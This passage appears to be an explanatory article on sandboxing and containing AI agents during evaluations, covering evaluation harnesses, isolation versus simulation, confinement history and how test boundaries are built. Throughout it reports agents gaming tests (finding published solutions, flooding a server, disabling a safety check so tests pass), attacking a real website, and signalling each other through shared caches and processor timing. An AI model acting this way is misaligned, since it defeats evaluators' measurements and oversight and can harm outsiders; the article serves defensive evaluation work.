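# Sandboxing and containment of AI agents: why tests are kept apart from the real world, and what simulated tests can show

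## AI agents, capability tests and what a sandbox is

Sandboxing is the practice of running a program in a restricted environment, where limits on files, memory and network access keep its mistakes from spreading. Software engineers have long run untrusted code this way. Researchers have used the same technique to test language models since the models began to run commands, open web pages and edit files as well as answer questions. An AI agent is a language model that uses such tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. An agent may be able to break into a server or wreck the machine it works on, and researchers want to learn this before release and without a real victim. In their work, a sandbox is a restricted environment in which the agent's actions take effect. It may be cut off from the outside world, built from imitations of real systems, or both. Much confusion comes from assuming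 that a sandbox with one of these features must also have the other.

### The agent and its evaluator

A language model takes in text and produces text. A fairly simple piece of software around it turns it into an agent. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, use the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In the loop they describe, the software keeps a list of messages, starting with the standing instructions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. If the model's reply includes a tool request, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the list and sends the longer list back. In their example, a user wants next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The agent has to fetch the forecast with one tool and write the file with another, and the model chooses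 each step after receiving the result of the previous one.

Engineers call this surrounding software the agent harness, or scaffold. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together, so a failure may come from either. A model that fails with only a command line may do much better with well-made tools, and a published score always measures the model in a particular harness.

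The evaluator is the person or team who sets the task, prepares the environment and reads the results. Some evaluators work for the developer, others for a government or an outside organisation. They need software called an evaluation harness to hand out tasks, record every step and grade the attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built one such harness, Inspect, and offers it free as open-source code. It comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations. The sandboxing tools for Inspect came out in August 2025. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the institute has helped its American counterpart and two independent testing organisations, METR and Apollo Research, to adopt them.

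### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

A capability test measures what an agent can do when it tries, while a propensity test measures what it tends to do when it has a choice. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, illustrates the difference with an imaginary system that can write malicious code but only does so when someone explicitly asks. A coding test would show that the system has this ability, but not whether it tends to use it unasked. Watching the system do ordinary work would show the tendency but not the ability.

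The two tests need different set-ups. A common capability test in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the evaluator hides a piece of secret text, the "flag", on another machine, and the agent has to break in and bring it back. The evaluator wants to measure the best the agent can do, so anything that makes the agent hold back makes the measurement less accurate. Evaluators therefore often switch off some of a released model's safeguards, which are the trained refusals, filters and classifiers that stop it from doing harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives this reason for testing without the safeguards of the company's released products, and adds that the practice is safe only with appropriate containment. Containment is the full set of measures, including monitoring and shutdown, that keep a test's effects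 inside an agreed boundary.

A propensity test has to separate what an agent chooses to do from what it is able to do. *PropensityBench* does this by simulating access to powerful tools. According to Scale AI, which hosts the benchmark, the agent can finish each job in an acceptable way or in a way that amounts to using a dangerous capability. The designers make both equally effective, so an agent that picks the dangerous tool did not need it. The researchers then add pressure, such as scarce resources or the prospect of more autonomy. They found that models frequently chose the high-risk tool under pressure, although the same models could not have carried out the dangerous act unaided. Because the tools were simulated, it takes a further argument to conclude that the models would behave the same way in real use.

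A single run can provide evidence about both an agent's ability and its tendencies. If an agent told to fetch one file from one server also tries a neighboring server, its success or failure is evidence about its ability, while the extra attempt shows something about how it tends to behave.

### One test run, step by step

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent can get a file named "payroll" off the file server of Tallowmere Freight, a made-up company. The evaluator first specifies the agent's instructions, the answer that counts as success, the files that each machine should hold and the kind of sandbox to use. When the run starts, Inspect creates the sandbox, which in a simple case is a pair of Docker containers. A container is a walled-off package of software that behaves much like a small separate computer but shares the core of its host's operating system. The agent works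 in one container. The other serves as Tallowmere's server, and Inspect copies the payroll file into it. AISI's *Sandboxing*, the manual page for this part of Inspect, gives an example of this kind in which the second container is named "victim".

Inspect then sends the model the instructions and a description of each tool. The model runs elsewhere, often on its developer's servers, and can send back only text. It might start by checking which machines are on the network. To do this, it writes a structured request that names the tool, such as a command line, and gives the command to run. AISI's *Custom Tools*, another page of the manual, states that the model never calls the tool directly. Inspect reads the request, calls the tool and returns the result.

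The tool passes the command to the agent's container, which runs it and returns any printed output as text. Inspect adds this text to the list of messages and sends the list to the model, which writes its next request. Inspect returns ordinary errors the same way, so if a command takes too long or tries to open a file that the agent has no permission to read, the model can try something else. If Inspect loses its connection to the container, the run fails, because the fault has nothing to do with the agent. By default, output over 10 megabytes can come back with its beginning missing and no error to mark the loss, so the model or a scoring program may treat partial output as complete.

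The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or reaches a limit on the number of steps. A scorer, which may be a short program, a second model or a person, then grades the run. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the transcript, which is the complete record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. This distinction matters particularly for agents. A booking agent's transcript may end with a statement that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. For Tallowmere, a careful scorer would check for the contents of the payroll file and ignore any claim of success. Inspect then deletes the containers unless the evaluator asks to keep them for examination.

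A single attempt is weak evidence of what an agent will do, because the same model may act differently each time it meets the same task. Evaluators therefore repeat the run, and the right measure depends on what they are testing for. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, written pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that all *k* attempts succeed, written pass^k, is *p*^*k*. Pass^k matters to a customer who wants the agent to work every time. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a 75% success rate gets through three attempts in a row only about 42% of the time. Pass@k matters to someone testing for danger, because a single success can be enough to cause harm. An agent that steals the payroll file in one attempt out of ten will steal it at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time.

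### The model stays outside

AISI deliberately designed Inspect so that the sandbox contains a model's commands and their effects, while the model itself runs elsewhere. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends in the commands the model requests, so everything that happens inside begins with something Inspect has allowed. The separation also lets an evaluator change the environment, or make it stricter for a more capable model, without rebuilding the rest.

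OpenAI describes the same arrangement as the British institute. Its *Sandbox Agents*, a guide for developers who build agents on OpenAI's models, separates the harness, which handles model calls, approvals and run records, from the compute, where commands run and files change. According to OpenAI, this lets developers keep passwords, billing and audit logs on trusted machines and give the sandbox only narrow credentials.

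The sandbox's boundary is easy to misjudge, though. A tool's own code runs in Inspect's main process, outside the sandbox, and only the work that the tool explicitly sends to the container runs inside. The web-search tool sends nothing to the container, so it still works when an evaluator cuts the container off from the network. The same goes for any home-made tool that makes its own connections, as AISI's manual warns. Evaluators therefore need to check every route by which the agent can act, not just the container. The text that the container returns is another possible weak point. AISI acknowledges that agents might in future use injection attacks from inside a sandbox to reach Inspect's own code, and says it is still considering defences.

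### Isolation and simulation are separate questions

Isolation means technical limits that keep actions inside a test from affecting anything outside it. AISI sorts these into limits on tools, on the host machine and on the network. Simulation means replacing real systems, people or data with stand-ins. An evaluator has to arrange isolation and simulation separately, so there are four possible combinations. In the table, a "live system" is a computer, network or service in real use, where actions on it would affect its owner or users.

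| Combination | What the agent is up against | What its commands can reach | Who bears a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated and simulated | An imitation server that the evaluator wrote | The test machines | The evaluator |
| Isolated, with real software | A private copy of server software that companies use | The test machines | The evaluator |
| Connected to the internet, with a fictional target | Whatever answers to the invented name, or whatever else the agent finds | Any machine on the internet that responds | A stranger who has agreed to nothing |
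| Connected to the internet, with a real target | A live system whose owner has agreed to the test | That system and any other that responds | The owner, and possibly strangers |

**Isolated and simulated.** The evaluator writes a small program that behaves like a file server, puts it in the second container and connects the two containers by an internal network that carries traffic only between them. If the agent guesses passwords, deletes the payroll file or crashes Tallowmere's server, the evaluator can start a fresh container. The drawback is that the simulated server has only the weaknesses the evaluator thought to include, so a successful attack may not show that the agent could break into a real one. How closely the simulated server matches a real one, called its fidelity, is an open question in every test of this kind.

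In an **isolated test with real software**, the evaluator replaces the imitation with a file server that companies actually run, in the same version and with the same flaws. The network stays closed, and Tallowmere and its payroll are still invented, but breaking into real software is stronger evidence of an agent's ability than breaking into an imitation. Security specialists call a closed network of machines for practising or testing attack and defence a cyber range. Isolation keeps the agent's commands inside the network, but people could still use what the test reveals elsewhere. An attack that works on one copy of a program may work on every other copy, so the transcript of a successful run can itself need protection.

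An evaluator can easily connect a sandbox with a fictional target to the internet by mistake. If the evaluator supplies no network settings, Inspect generates a configuration with no network access. But to add a second container for the server of Tallowmere, the fictional company, the evaluator has to write a configuration file. According to AISI's manual, this file replaces the generated one entirely, including the line that switches the network off. Docker allows outgoing internet connections by default, so if the evaluator forgets to put that line in the new file, the sandbox has internet access.

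Suppose this happens and Tallowmere's container fails to start. The agent finds no server where it expected one, so it tries the company's name with ".com" on the end. The evaluator never checked whether anybody owned that address, and somebody does. A machine at the address responds, and the agent starts guessing passwords.

The agent's commands can reach real machines even though everyone involved would call this a simulation. The designer invented the company, and the operator's instructions, which are most of what the agent has to go on, said that the exercise was simulated and had no internet access. But a made-up name leads to a simulated server only if the evaluator has put a stand-in where the agent will look and has stopped it from looking elsewhere. The story may even add to the danger, because an agent that believes every machine is fake has no reason to avoid damaging one. In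 one evaluation that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the fictional company did share its name with a live domain.

Internet engineers anticipated a version of this problem long before AI agents existed. In *Reserved Top Level DNS Names*, Eastlake and Panitz (1999) permanently reserved several address endings, including ".test", ".example" and ".invalid", which can never clash with a real address on the public internet. They warned that experimental software can escape from a closed testbed and run against the live name system. If Tallowmere's address had ended in ".test", it would not have led the agent to a real site. This precaution is easy but partial. An agent could still search for the company's name online or try other machines at random, and an attentive one may well notice the ending and conclude that it is in a test.

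**Connected, with a real target.** The evaluator can find an existing company that will let the agent try to get a file from its live server, which removes any doubt about whether the server is realistic. Because the risk is obvious, evaluators usually get written permission, list the machines that the agent may touch and keep someone at hand to stop the run. If both tests are connected to the internet, one on an invented company may be more dangerous, even though it looks less reckless, because nobody takes these precautions for a target they believe does not exist.

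### What "AI Sandboxes" counts as a sandbox

Because the word "sandbox" is used loosely, a reviewer who learns only that an agent "passed in a sandbox" does not know which of these tests took place. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), a June paper from Fujitsu's European research laboratory, proposes a definition to address this, covering robots and industrial controllers as well as software agents. It defines an AI sandbox as a controlled and instrumented environment for testing AI systems under bounded risk, with explicit mechanisms for isolation, monitoring, intervention and capturing evidence. The environment may be simulated, emulated, virtualised or "supervised in the real world". This is wider than AISI's usage, in which sandboxes are always isolated.

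They write the definition as a list of eight parts:

*S* = (*U*, *E*, *B*, *C*, *M*, *I*, *A*, *R*)

In the isolated version of the Tallowmere test, the system under test, *U*, is the agent. The model of the environment, *E*, is the imitation server, and the boundary, *B*, is the closed network. *C* covers everything the evaluator can vary, such as password strength. *M* is the logging that measures the run, and *I* is the means of intervening in it, such as a kill switch. *A* is the evidence left after the run, mainly transcripts and configuration files. *R* is the residual risk, which is whatever could still cross the boundary despite the controls.

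The framework is useful as a checklist, though its notation proves nothing by itself. It synthesizes existing literature and focuses mostly on physical machines. Applying it to the connected test with a fictional company shows that *E* was worked out carefully, with staff and a payroll, while *B* is just a sentence in the agent's instructions.

Singh and colleagues then distinguish five types of sandbox, each with its own way of going wrong:

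- A *simulation-based* sandbox is an artificial world in which a robot, a vehicle or a program can act again and again under controlled variation. It misleads when people claim more about the real world than the model can support.
- A *digital twin* is a virtual copy of a physical thing, such as a production line, that takes in data from the original. The connection that keeps the copy up to date can also give an attacker a way in.
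- An *adversarial* or *security* sandbox is a contained setting for attacks and faults, and cyber ranges belong here. Its results are weak if the imagined attacker is too limited or the target too abstract.
- An *agent-based* sandbox gives a software agent tools, websites and tasks whose state changes as it works. It tends to leave out the legal, privacy and security consequences that the same actions would have elsewhere.
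- A *regulatory* sandbox is a legal or administrative arrangement.

The types overlap. The Tallowmere test, for example, is both agent-based and adversarial. In the paper's scheme, a simulator differs from a cyber range in being bounded by its model of the world rather than by its network, which is the same distinction as the one between simulation and isolation. Evaluators often combine types to fill a gap in the evidence, but Singh and colleagues caution that each connection can give commands or data a new way to cross, so two sandboxes that were secure alone may leak once connected.

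In law, a regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial scheme in which an authority lets a firm try out a product within agreed limits, and both learn from the trial. Unlike the other kinds of sandbox, it does not have to isolate anything, and a firm's participation does not count as a technical test of its product.

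## The argument for testing apart from live systems

Computer scientists studied how to confine untrustworthy programs half a century before there were AI agents to test. They wanted to confine different things from today's evaluators, and for different reasons, so only some of their pessimism about confinement applies to sandboxed tests.

### What earlier writers wanted to confine

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives private data to a program someone else wrote. If the program does its job badly, the customer has the wrong results as evidence and can demand compensation. The program may also send the data to the program's owner, and such a leak generally leaves no trace. Lampson therefore wanted a way to run any program without anything about the customer's input reaching anyone else.

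Lampson listed the ways he could think of for a program to leak a customer's data. The program could write the data into one of its owner's files, or encode it in the bill for its services, since the owner has to receive a copy. It could also vary how hard it worked the computer, in a pattern that a second program could detect from the computer's speed. He called this last method a covert channel, meaning a path not intended for passing information. A program that calls no other program cannot leak, but Lampson thought this rule "quite impractical", because even routine requests to the operating system can carry information. He settled for weaker rules, such as letting the customer dictate what goes into the bill, and for limiting the rate of a leak where stopping it would take too many resources. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex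 system.

*The leakproof singularity* (2009) reports a talk by the philosopher David Chalmers on the singularity, a supposed runaway growth in machine intelligence. He thought simulated evolution was the most plausible route to machines more intelligent than people, ahead of direct programming, learning and the emulation of brains. He also thought it was the safest, because the evolution could take place in a virtual world that people had built and could watch. He wanted to confine the minds to that world, and added a rule of "no red pills", after the pill in *The Matrix* that lets people out of a simulated world.

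By 2010 Chalmers had concluded that a perfectly leakproof virtual world was impossible, or at least pointless. People have to observe such a world to get any use from it, and whatever they observe can influence them. If a mind far beyond the human level understood human psychology, it could talk its observers into letting it out, so they would also have to keep information about humanity from leaking in. He still recommended virtual worlds for the early stages, when people could check whether a system was benign before giving it access to anything else.

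In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined a narrower design, an "Oracle AI" that acts on the world only by answering questions. They worried about a superintelligent system with flawed goals because it would have great power over the future. They found that even an oracle presented considerable challenges. One obvious difficulty is that people act on its answers.

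Today's evaluators aim only to confine an agent for the length of a test. If it does well, its developer will probably release it and connect it to the internet. During the test, the evaluators want to contain the agent's actions, above all any command that would reach somebody else's machine. They let information out, because they run the test to get the transcript. They cannot keep the agent ignorant of people, because language models learn from human writing. The agent must also be able to work in its sandbox, or the evaluators have nothing to measure. Lampson, by contrast, accepted that some programs would stop working under confinement, so long as none of them leaked.

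Chalmers's conclusion about minds far beyond the human level does not settle whether a sandbox can contain a present-day agent during a short test. Lampson's problem, that a program can leak information through channels nobody thought to list, applies almost unchanged. The channel need not be subtle. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, it was an ordinary internet connection.

### Four premises

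The present argument for sandboxed tests has four premises:

1. A capability test has to let the agent try, often with some safeguards off.
2. Nobody fully knows the agent's abilities and conduct beforehand.
3. Harm to live systems falls on people who did not agree to the test, and it may be irreversible.
4. A stand-in environment can supply enough of the evidence.

Therefore, evaluators should first run risky tests in a stand-in.

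A stand-in here is an isolated environment that holds imitations or private copies of real systems. The conclusion also assumes that nobody should put strangers at risk for evidence that is available without doing so, which few people would dispute. It says only that tests in a stand-in should come first, so a test on a live system may still follow. It doesn't apply to harmless tests, such as whether an agent can add up a spreadsheet.

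### Letting the agent try

Like Anthropic, Lu (2026) accepts in *Safe AI Evaluation* that evaluators may relax selected safeguards to see behaviour that the safeguards would suppress. If an agent refuses to guess Tallowmere's passwords, the evaluator learns that it refuses when the request is worded that way, but not whether it could have got in.

Overly strict test rules can also hide an agent's ability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs a test in which agents have to exploit a known software flaw. CAISI used to forbid agents to look up "any additional information" about the flaw. As its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains, human researchers would often download and inspect the program's source code, so the ban ruled out a legitimate method. An agent that obeyed it might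 have scored below its real ability. CAISI now allows the download and forbids only looking up detailed analyses of the flaw or ready-made attacks.

A critic might answer that evaluators should test the product as sold, because nobody will use the agent without its refusals and filters. On this view, evaluators who remove those safeguards create a danger and then need a sandbox to contain it.

Developers should also test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and that test is usually less risky, but it doesn't show what the model is capable of. Users find wordings that get round refusals, and developers change their filters after release. Nobody can judge how strong a safeguard needs to be without knowing what the model could do if the safeguard failed. Asking an agent to describe an attack is a poor substitute for letting it carry one out in a sandbox, because much of an agent's success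 comes from reading error messages and trying something else.

The criticism does narrow the premise, since evaluators should have a reason for each safeguard they remove. A model's trained refusals interfere with a hacking test, but a block on the outside network does not if the target is inside the sandbox.

### A test that turns into a search

Lu, who works at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, thinks testing an agent is an active optimisation process rather than the measurement of a fixed object. When a conventional program fails a test case, the run ends, and a programmer changes the code and tests it again. An agent that fails can change its approach during the run. It can make a new plan, pick another tool or write one, look somewhere else, or hand part of the job to a second agent. The evaluator has often specified the outcome and deliberately left the method open, so each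 retry adds pressure to find some route that works.

An evaluator designs the Tallowmere test with one route in mind, such as a weak password on the file server, but the agent searches every route its tools allow, including any the evaluator never considered. If the intended route is closed, perhaps because the evaluator set up the server incorrectly, the agent has more reason to try another service or the open internet. A faulty test may therefore be more dangerous than a sound one.

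CAISI's old test records include a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4o had to exploit a particular flaw by writing a specially formed request that would send a server into an endless loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding. The scoring program checked only whether the server had gone down, so the attempt passed. Nobody depended on that server, which existed for the test, but the same command against a live one could have caused an outage for its users.

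Because an evaluator is looking for behaviour that nobody has yet seen, Lu argues, the controls around a test should differ from those around a released product. Her comparison covers five points:

| | During evaluation | During deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about abilities | Evaluators investigate abilities and failures that the controls may never have met | Developers design controls around abilities they have assessed, and reassess them after changes |
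| Safeguards | Evaluators may relax selected ones to see what they suppress | Safeguards stay on |
| Place of the protective controls | Outside the boundary under test, so that relaxing a safeguard inside does not expose the real world | Throughout the system |
| Observation | High-risk runs may justify fuller records and a lower threshold for raising an alarm | Monitoring has to work at scale without too many false alarms |
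| Intervention | Evaluators may let an expected failure continue inside the boundary, but stop if containment is threatened or the run reaches agreed limits | Operators block or contain unsafe activity, then escalate according to its severity |

During a test, the agent's abilities are less certain and fewer safeguards restrain it, so the outer boundary has to make up for both. Without that boundary, an evaluation could endanger outsiders more than the finished product would. However, Lu's deployment column describes how deployment ought to go. In practice, users also discover abilities that no test revealed, so an agent's abilities are still uncertain in deployment, though less so than during a test.

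Lu argues that checking a specific safety condition can be easier than solving the agent's task. This is her reply to the objection that if nobody knows what an agent can do, nobody can know that a sandbox will contain it. A network rule can block the public internet without any analysis of how the agent plans to steal the payroll file, and a monitoring program can check whether a process is still running without being able to write the program behind it. She calls this solve-verify asymmetry and acknowledges that it does not apply to every safety property.

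Lampson's covert channels are one case where this reply falls short. It is very hard to check that a harmless-looking pattern of activity carries no message, whereas checking that a cable is unplugged is easy. The reply therefore only partly answers the objection, and it will probably get weaker as agents improve. The objection still doesn't support testing on live systems, because an agent able to break out of a sandbox would face no sandbox there. It supports stronger containment and, for some agents, leaving the safeguards on or not running the test.

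### Who bears the harm

Lu points out that an evaluation can harm organisations that did not train, test or host the model. Shutting down the agent may come too late to protect them, because it stops only activity that the evaluator still controls. If the agent has already changed another organisation's system or sent information out, shutting it down does not necessarily undo the effect. A company can often restore deleted files from a backup, but it cannot make leaked salary data private again.

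Companies already pay human specialists to attack their live systems under written agreements, and they could agree to the same from an agent. Such an agreement names the machines that may be attacked, and it is useful because the company can expect a professional to keep to the list. Nobody can promise that an agent will do so while its conduct is still partly unknown. The owner of a file server also cannot consent for every person whose details are on it. Consent may well be sufficient when the agent is familiar, the task is narrow and the data belong to the owner alone, and the case for using a stand-in first is then much weaker.

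A harder objection is that a sandbox may only postpone the harm. If the test misses a danger, people who never agreed to the risk will encounter it after release, and there will be many more of them than one live test could have affected. This is a serious reason to test outside the sandbox as well, but developers can still start there. Dangers found in the sandbox need not harm anyone outside it, and evaluators can look for the remaining ones in a small supervised trial before general release. The objection would succeed if good sandbox results made developers so confident that they skipped the trial.

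### Enough evidence for what?

The fourth premise is the most open to objection. An imitation server has only the weaknesses that somebody thought to give it, and an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026), which presents a simulation for testing agents on forecasting, describes live deployments as the most realistic tests available. It calls most game-like and economic simulations imperfect proxies for society, because either people designed the rules or a model generates what happens. Its own method replays real news, which works only because a forecast does not change the events it is about. Once an agent's actions can alter its surroundings, the record of what did happen no longer shows what would have happened next, and the researcher has to work that out.

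How much this matters depends on the decision the evidence has to support. A test on a stand-in is better at showing that an agent is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. If the agent breaks into a private copy of server software that thousands of companies run, that is already strong evidence of a dangerous ability, and attacking one of those companies would add little. If the agent fails, the evaluator learns much less, because the agent might have succeeded with a different harness or a few more attempts.

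The argument requires only that results from simulated tests be good enough to decide whether to take a further step, and with what precautions. For some questions, simulated tests can't provide even that. For example, a sandbox can't include the residents of a town who have talked to an agent every day for a year, and an evaluator who wants to know how such people change gains little by simulating them first.

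### The same test, again and again

Even if an agent could not harm anyone, an evaluator would still have reasons to test it in a closed environment, because the environment also affects the quality of the measurement.

The pass@k formula assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. This is roughly true when the evaluator starts each run with fresh containers, but it can quickly become false on a live server. An agent that succeeds one time in ten normally has about a 65% chance of getting in at least once in ten attempts. If the server's owner notices the third attempt and repairs the flaw, that chance drops to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. An evaluator who didn't know about the repair would underestimate the agent's ability.

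Models are hard to compare in live deployments because nobody can repeat a deployment exactly with a second model. Goel and colleagues note that live deployments are also slow and expensive. Their simulation replays the news from late December 2025 to late March 2026, one day at a time. The agent reads the articles that have appeared so far and forecasts the answers to 330 questions, such as who will become prime minister of Nepal. When a question resolves, the agent learns the outcome.

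The researchers can rerun the same three months as often as they like, which would be impossible with live events, so they can change a single condition and see what difference it makes. With OpenAI's GPT 5.5, for instance, they stopped the daily news and changed nothing else, and the share of questions that the agent answered correctly fell from 24.8% to 17.9%.

### Keeping the answers out

An agent with an internet connection may look up the answer to its own test. CAISI searched its old transcripts for this and other forms of cheating, and published the results in late 2025. A language model read the transcripts, and people confirmed each successful case. CAISI's *Background* to the work defines cheating as any solution that goes against the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke a stated rule or could have known better. This definition is meant for measurement and doesn't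 address the model's honesty.

One group of cases came from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks from past competitions. Contestants had published their solutions online, and some agents found them. Across 40 tasks, CAISI identified three cases in which GPT-5 succeeded this way and one in which its predecessor o3 did. It found none among nine other models. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real past bugs in open-source programs, o3 twice downloaded a newer version of the software that already included the fix. CAISI had left internet access on so that agcould install the software packages they needed.

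These numbers are small, but CAISI cautions that its search may have missed cases, and they come from models that their developers have since replaced. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models tried at least once to guess a Cybench flag without solving the task, though none guessed right. Other researchers cited by CAISI have found larger effects. Scale AI caught models searching for answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts many public tests, and performance fell by about 15% when it blocked the site. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made versions of common tests that no honest solution could pass. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. An open connection may therefore distort scores more now than it did in 2025.

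Some problems arise inside the sandbox, and closing off the network does not prevent them. CAISI once left a Cybench flag in a configuration file that the agents could read, and the agents found it. In five SWE-bench Verified tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini passed the automatic checks without properly fixing the bug. In one of these tasks, a built-in safety check kept stopping the program, and the agent disabled that check.

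Forecasting tests are especially easy to spoil, because the answer to every question appears in the news a little later. Goel and colleagues first tried a commercial search service, Brave, with a filter meant to exclude anything published after the simulated date. In one run, the simulated date was 30 January, and the agent searched for the favourites in the women's downhill race at the Winter Olympics. Brave returned a page dated 9 January that already listed the medal winners from February. Somebody had updated the page without changing its date.

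Goel and colleagues then replaced live search with a frozen collection of about 7.4 million news articles. Each time the agent asks to move to the next day, the environment adds that day's articles to a folder the agent can read. The search tool cannot return later articles, and the sandbox blocks every outside connection except the one to the company that runs the model. To rank the search results, the researchers chose a smaller model that had finished training in mid-2025, so that knowledge of later events could not influence which articles came first. They also chose questions that resolve after the tested models' training data ends, since no sandbox can remove an answer that a model has already learned.

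### When safety and measurement pull apart

Good measurement and safety should be treated as separate requirements, even though both seem to favour a closed environment. CAISI's current settings show why. It now runs coding tests entirely offline, but in its cybersecurity tests it lets agents install packages and visit a list of approved sites. This makes sense for measurement. A coding agent can usually do its work without the internet, and with access it could often find the finished repair through a quick search. An agent attacking a server has more legitimate uses for a connection. It may consult a program's documentation or, in a cryptography task, a public database of factorised numbers, and without them it might score below what it could do in practice.

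CAISI reached these settings by weighing cheating against realism. Weighing the danger to outsiders would probably favor the opposite settings. An agent told to break into a server, perhaps with its refusals switched off, needs a closed network more than an agent fixing a bug, which has little reason to harm anybody. Allowing package installation also carries risk. Lu gives the example of an agent that uploads a message to a shared package service, opening a channel to other agents that should be working separately. An evaluator can block uploads, but even a download request carries a little text out of the sandbox, much as the bill did in Lampson's case.

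By contrast, the agents in the forecasting simulation read old news and submit probabilities, so they pose little danger. The researchers still needed tighter control over incoming information than safety alone would have required.

For a hacking test, an evaluator can often keep the network closed and still give the agent the packages and documents it needs by copying them in beforehand. If the evaluator leaves out something useful, the agent's score may be too low. That is usually better than leaving a way out of a test run with the safeguards off, as long as whoever decides about the release treats the score as a lower bound on what the agent can do.

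## How the boundary around a test is built and checked

An evaluator who wants to cut a test off from the internet needs to set up the network so that no traffic leaves it. Telling the agent "you have no internet access" states the limit but doesn't enforce it. Krzyzanowski (2020), in *Application Sandboxing*, describes a sandbox for ordinary software as something that both defines what a program may do and enforces those limits.

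### When the instruction is wrong

An instruction can fail even if the agent believes it. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes a 2026 test, run with an outside company, in which OpenAI's model was told it had no internet access when it did. The statement was a false description of the network, so the model couldn't disobey it. The model attacked a real website, apparently believing it was still inside the exercise. A direct order to leave outside machines alone would have been better, but an agent that thinks every machine it can reach is part of the test will think it is following that order even while attacking a real one.

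An agent may also understand a true instruction and ignore it. In *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and cyber security agency, cautions testers against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. OpenAI now wants the limits on an agent's access to hold even against "sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach" them, the Indian news agency IANS reports in *Rogue AI threat* (2026).

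Evaluators still need good instructions, because a network rule can't enforce every limit they want. It can keep an agent to the two servers of Tallowmere Freight, the invented company, but if the agent has to be able to reach both, the evaluators must tell it that only one is a permitted target. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, treats what an agent can reach and what it may do there as separate problems. In its example, an agent had permission to call a gym's booking service, but nothing limited whose reservations it could act on.

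### What each layer has to guarantee

In October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which gives voluntary advice on training and testing agents. It uses "super intelligence", the term the US government now prefers for what most people call AI. The agencies tell evaluators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". An evaluator who takes this seriously has to ask, for each layer of the boundary, what would still protect outsiders if that layer failed.

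**The host.** The innermost layer has to keep the agent's commands from affecting the computer that runs the sandbox. A container gives fairly weak protection because it shares the core of the host's operating system. A virtual machine adds a barrier by imitating a whole computer with its own operating system. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) reports a tester's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with hacking skills, because so much software is exposed to attack. A reader's comment below the post, which seems to quote the same tester, describes a trial against Firecracker, a virtual machine designed for security with few features. The agent crashed the machine but did not escape, though the tester thought it might have with more time. This is one person's experiment, but it supports the old security engineering rule of removing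 every feature the job does not need.

The agent should be able to read only the files the test requires and write only to storage the evaluator can erase afterward. The answer key, the scoring program and the logs belong outside the sandbox.

**Credentials and personal data.** Tallowmere's passwords should work only inside the sandbox, and its payroll should list invented people so that the agent has no real salaries to leak. Some tests need a credential that works outside it, for instance to use a paid service. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of the company KloudStax, separates how long a credential lasts from whether the agent holds it. If the credential expires quickly, a leaked copy soon becomes useless. If a go-between program called a proxy adds the credential to each outgoing request,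 the agent never sees it.

Thakker is talking about agents at work in companies, but his warning also applies to tests. Neither measure stops an agent from misusing access it legitimately has. A proxy that attaches the credential to any request the agent makes lets the agent do everything the credential allows, so the proxy needs its own list of permitted destinations and separate permissions for each agent. He adds that storing the secret in a vault on the agent's own machine only moves the secret.

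For network access, the three agencies recommend a strict allowlist where possible and a monitored gateway for whatever traffic remains. An allowlist permits a short list of addresses and refuses all others. A list of forbidden addresses would be much weaker, because the evaluator would have to think of every address that could cause trouble.

Each entry on an allowlist is software that the agent can communicate with and may be able to attack, so someone has to secure and watch even a short list. After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI reduced the connections through which its models might reach the internet but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the company then had its own agents attack this setup, and they found weaknesses in almost all of these services.

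**Disposable machines.** If every run starts on a fresh machine and the evaluator destroys it afterwards, nothing the agent changed there should survive. The agencies advise evaluators to do this wherever possible, to restrict agents to intended communication channels, and to look for places where an agent could leave something that keeps working after the run.

A shared service can undo the benefit of separate sandboxes. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) writes that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared package cache, a local store of downloaded software, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did (quoted in Willison, 2026). The cache connected the sandboxes, though each may have been sound on its own.

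Shared hardware can have the same effect. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's attacking agents found a way to signal each other through the timing of a shared processor. This is very close to Lampson's covert channel.

### Nested containment

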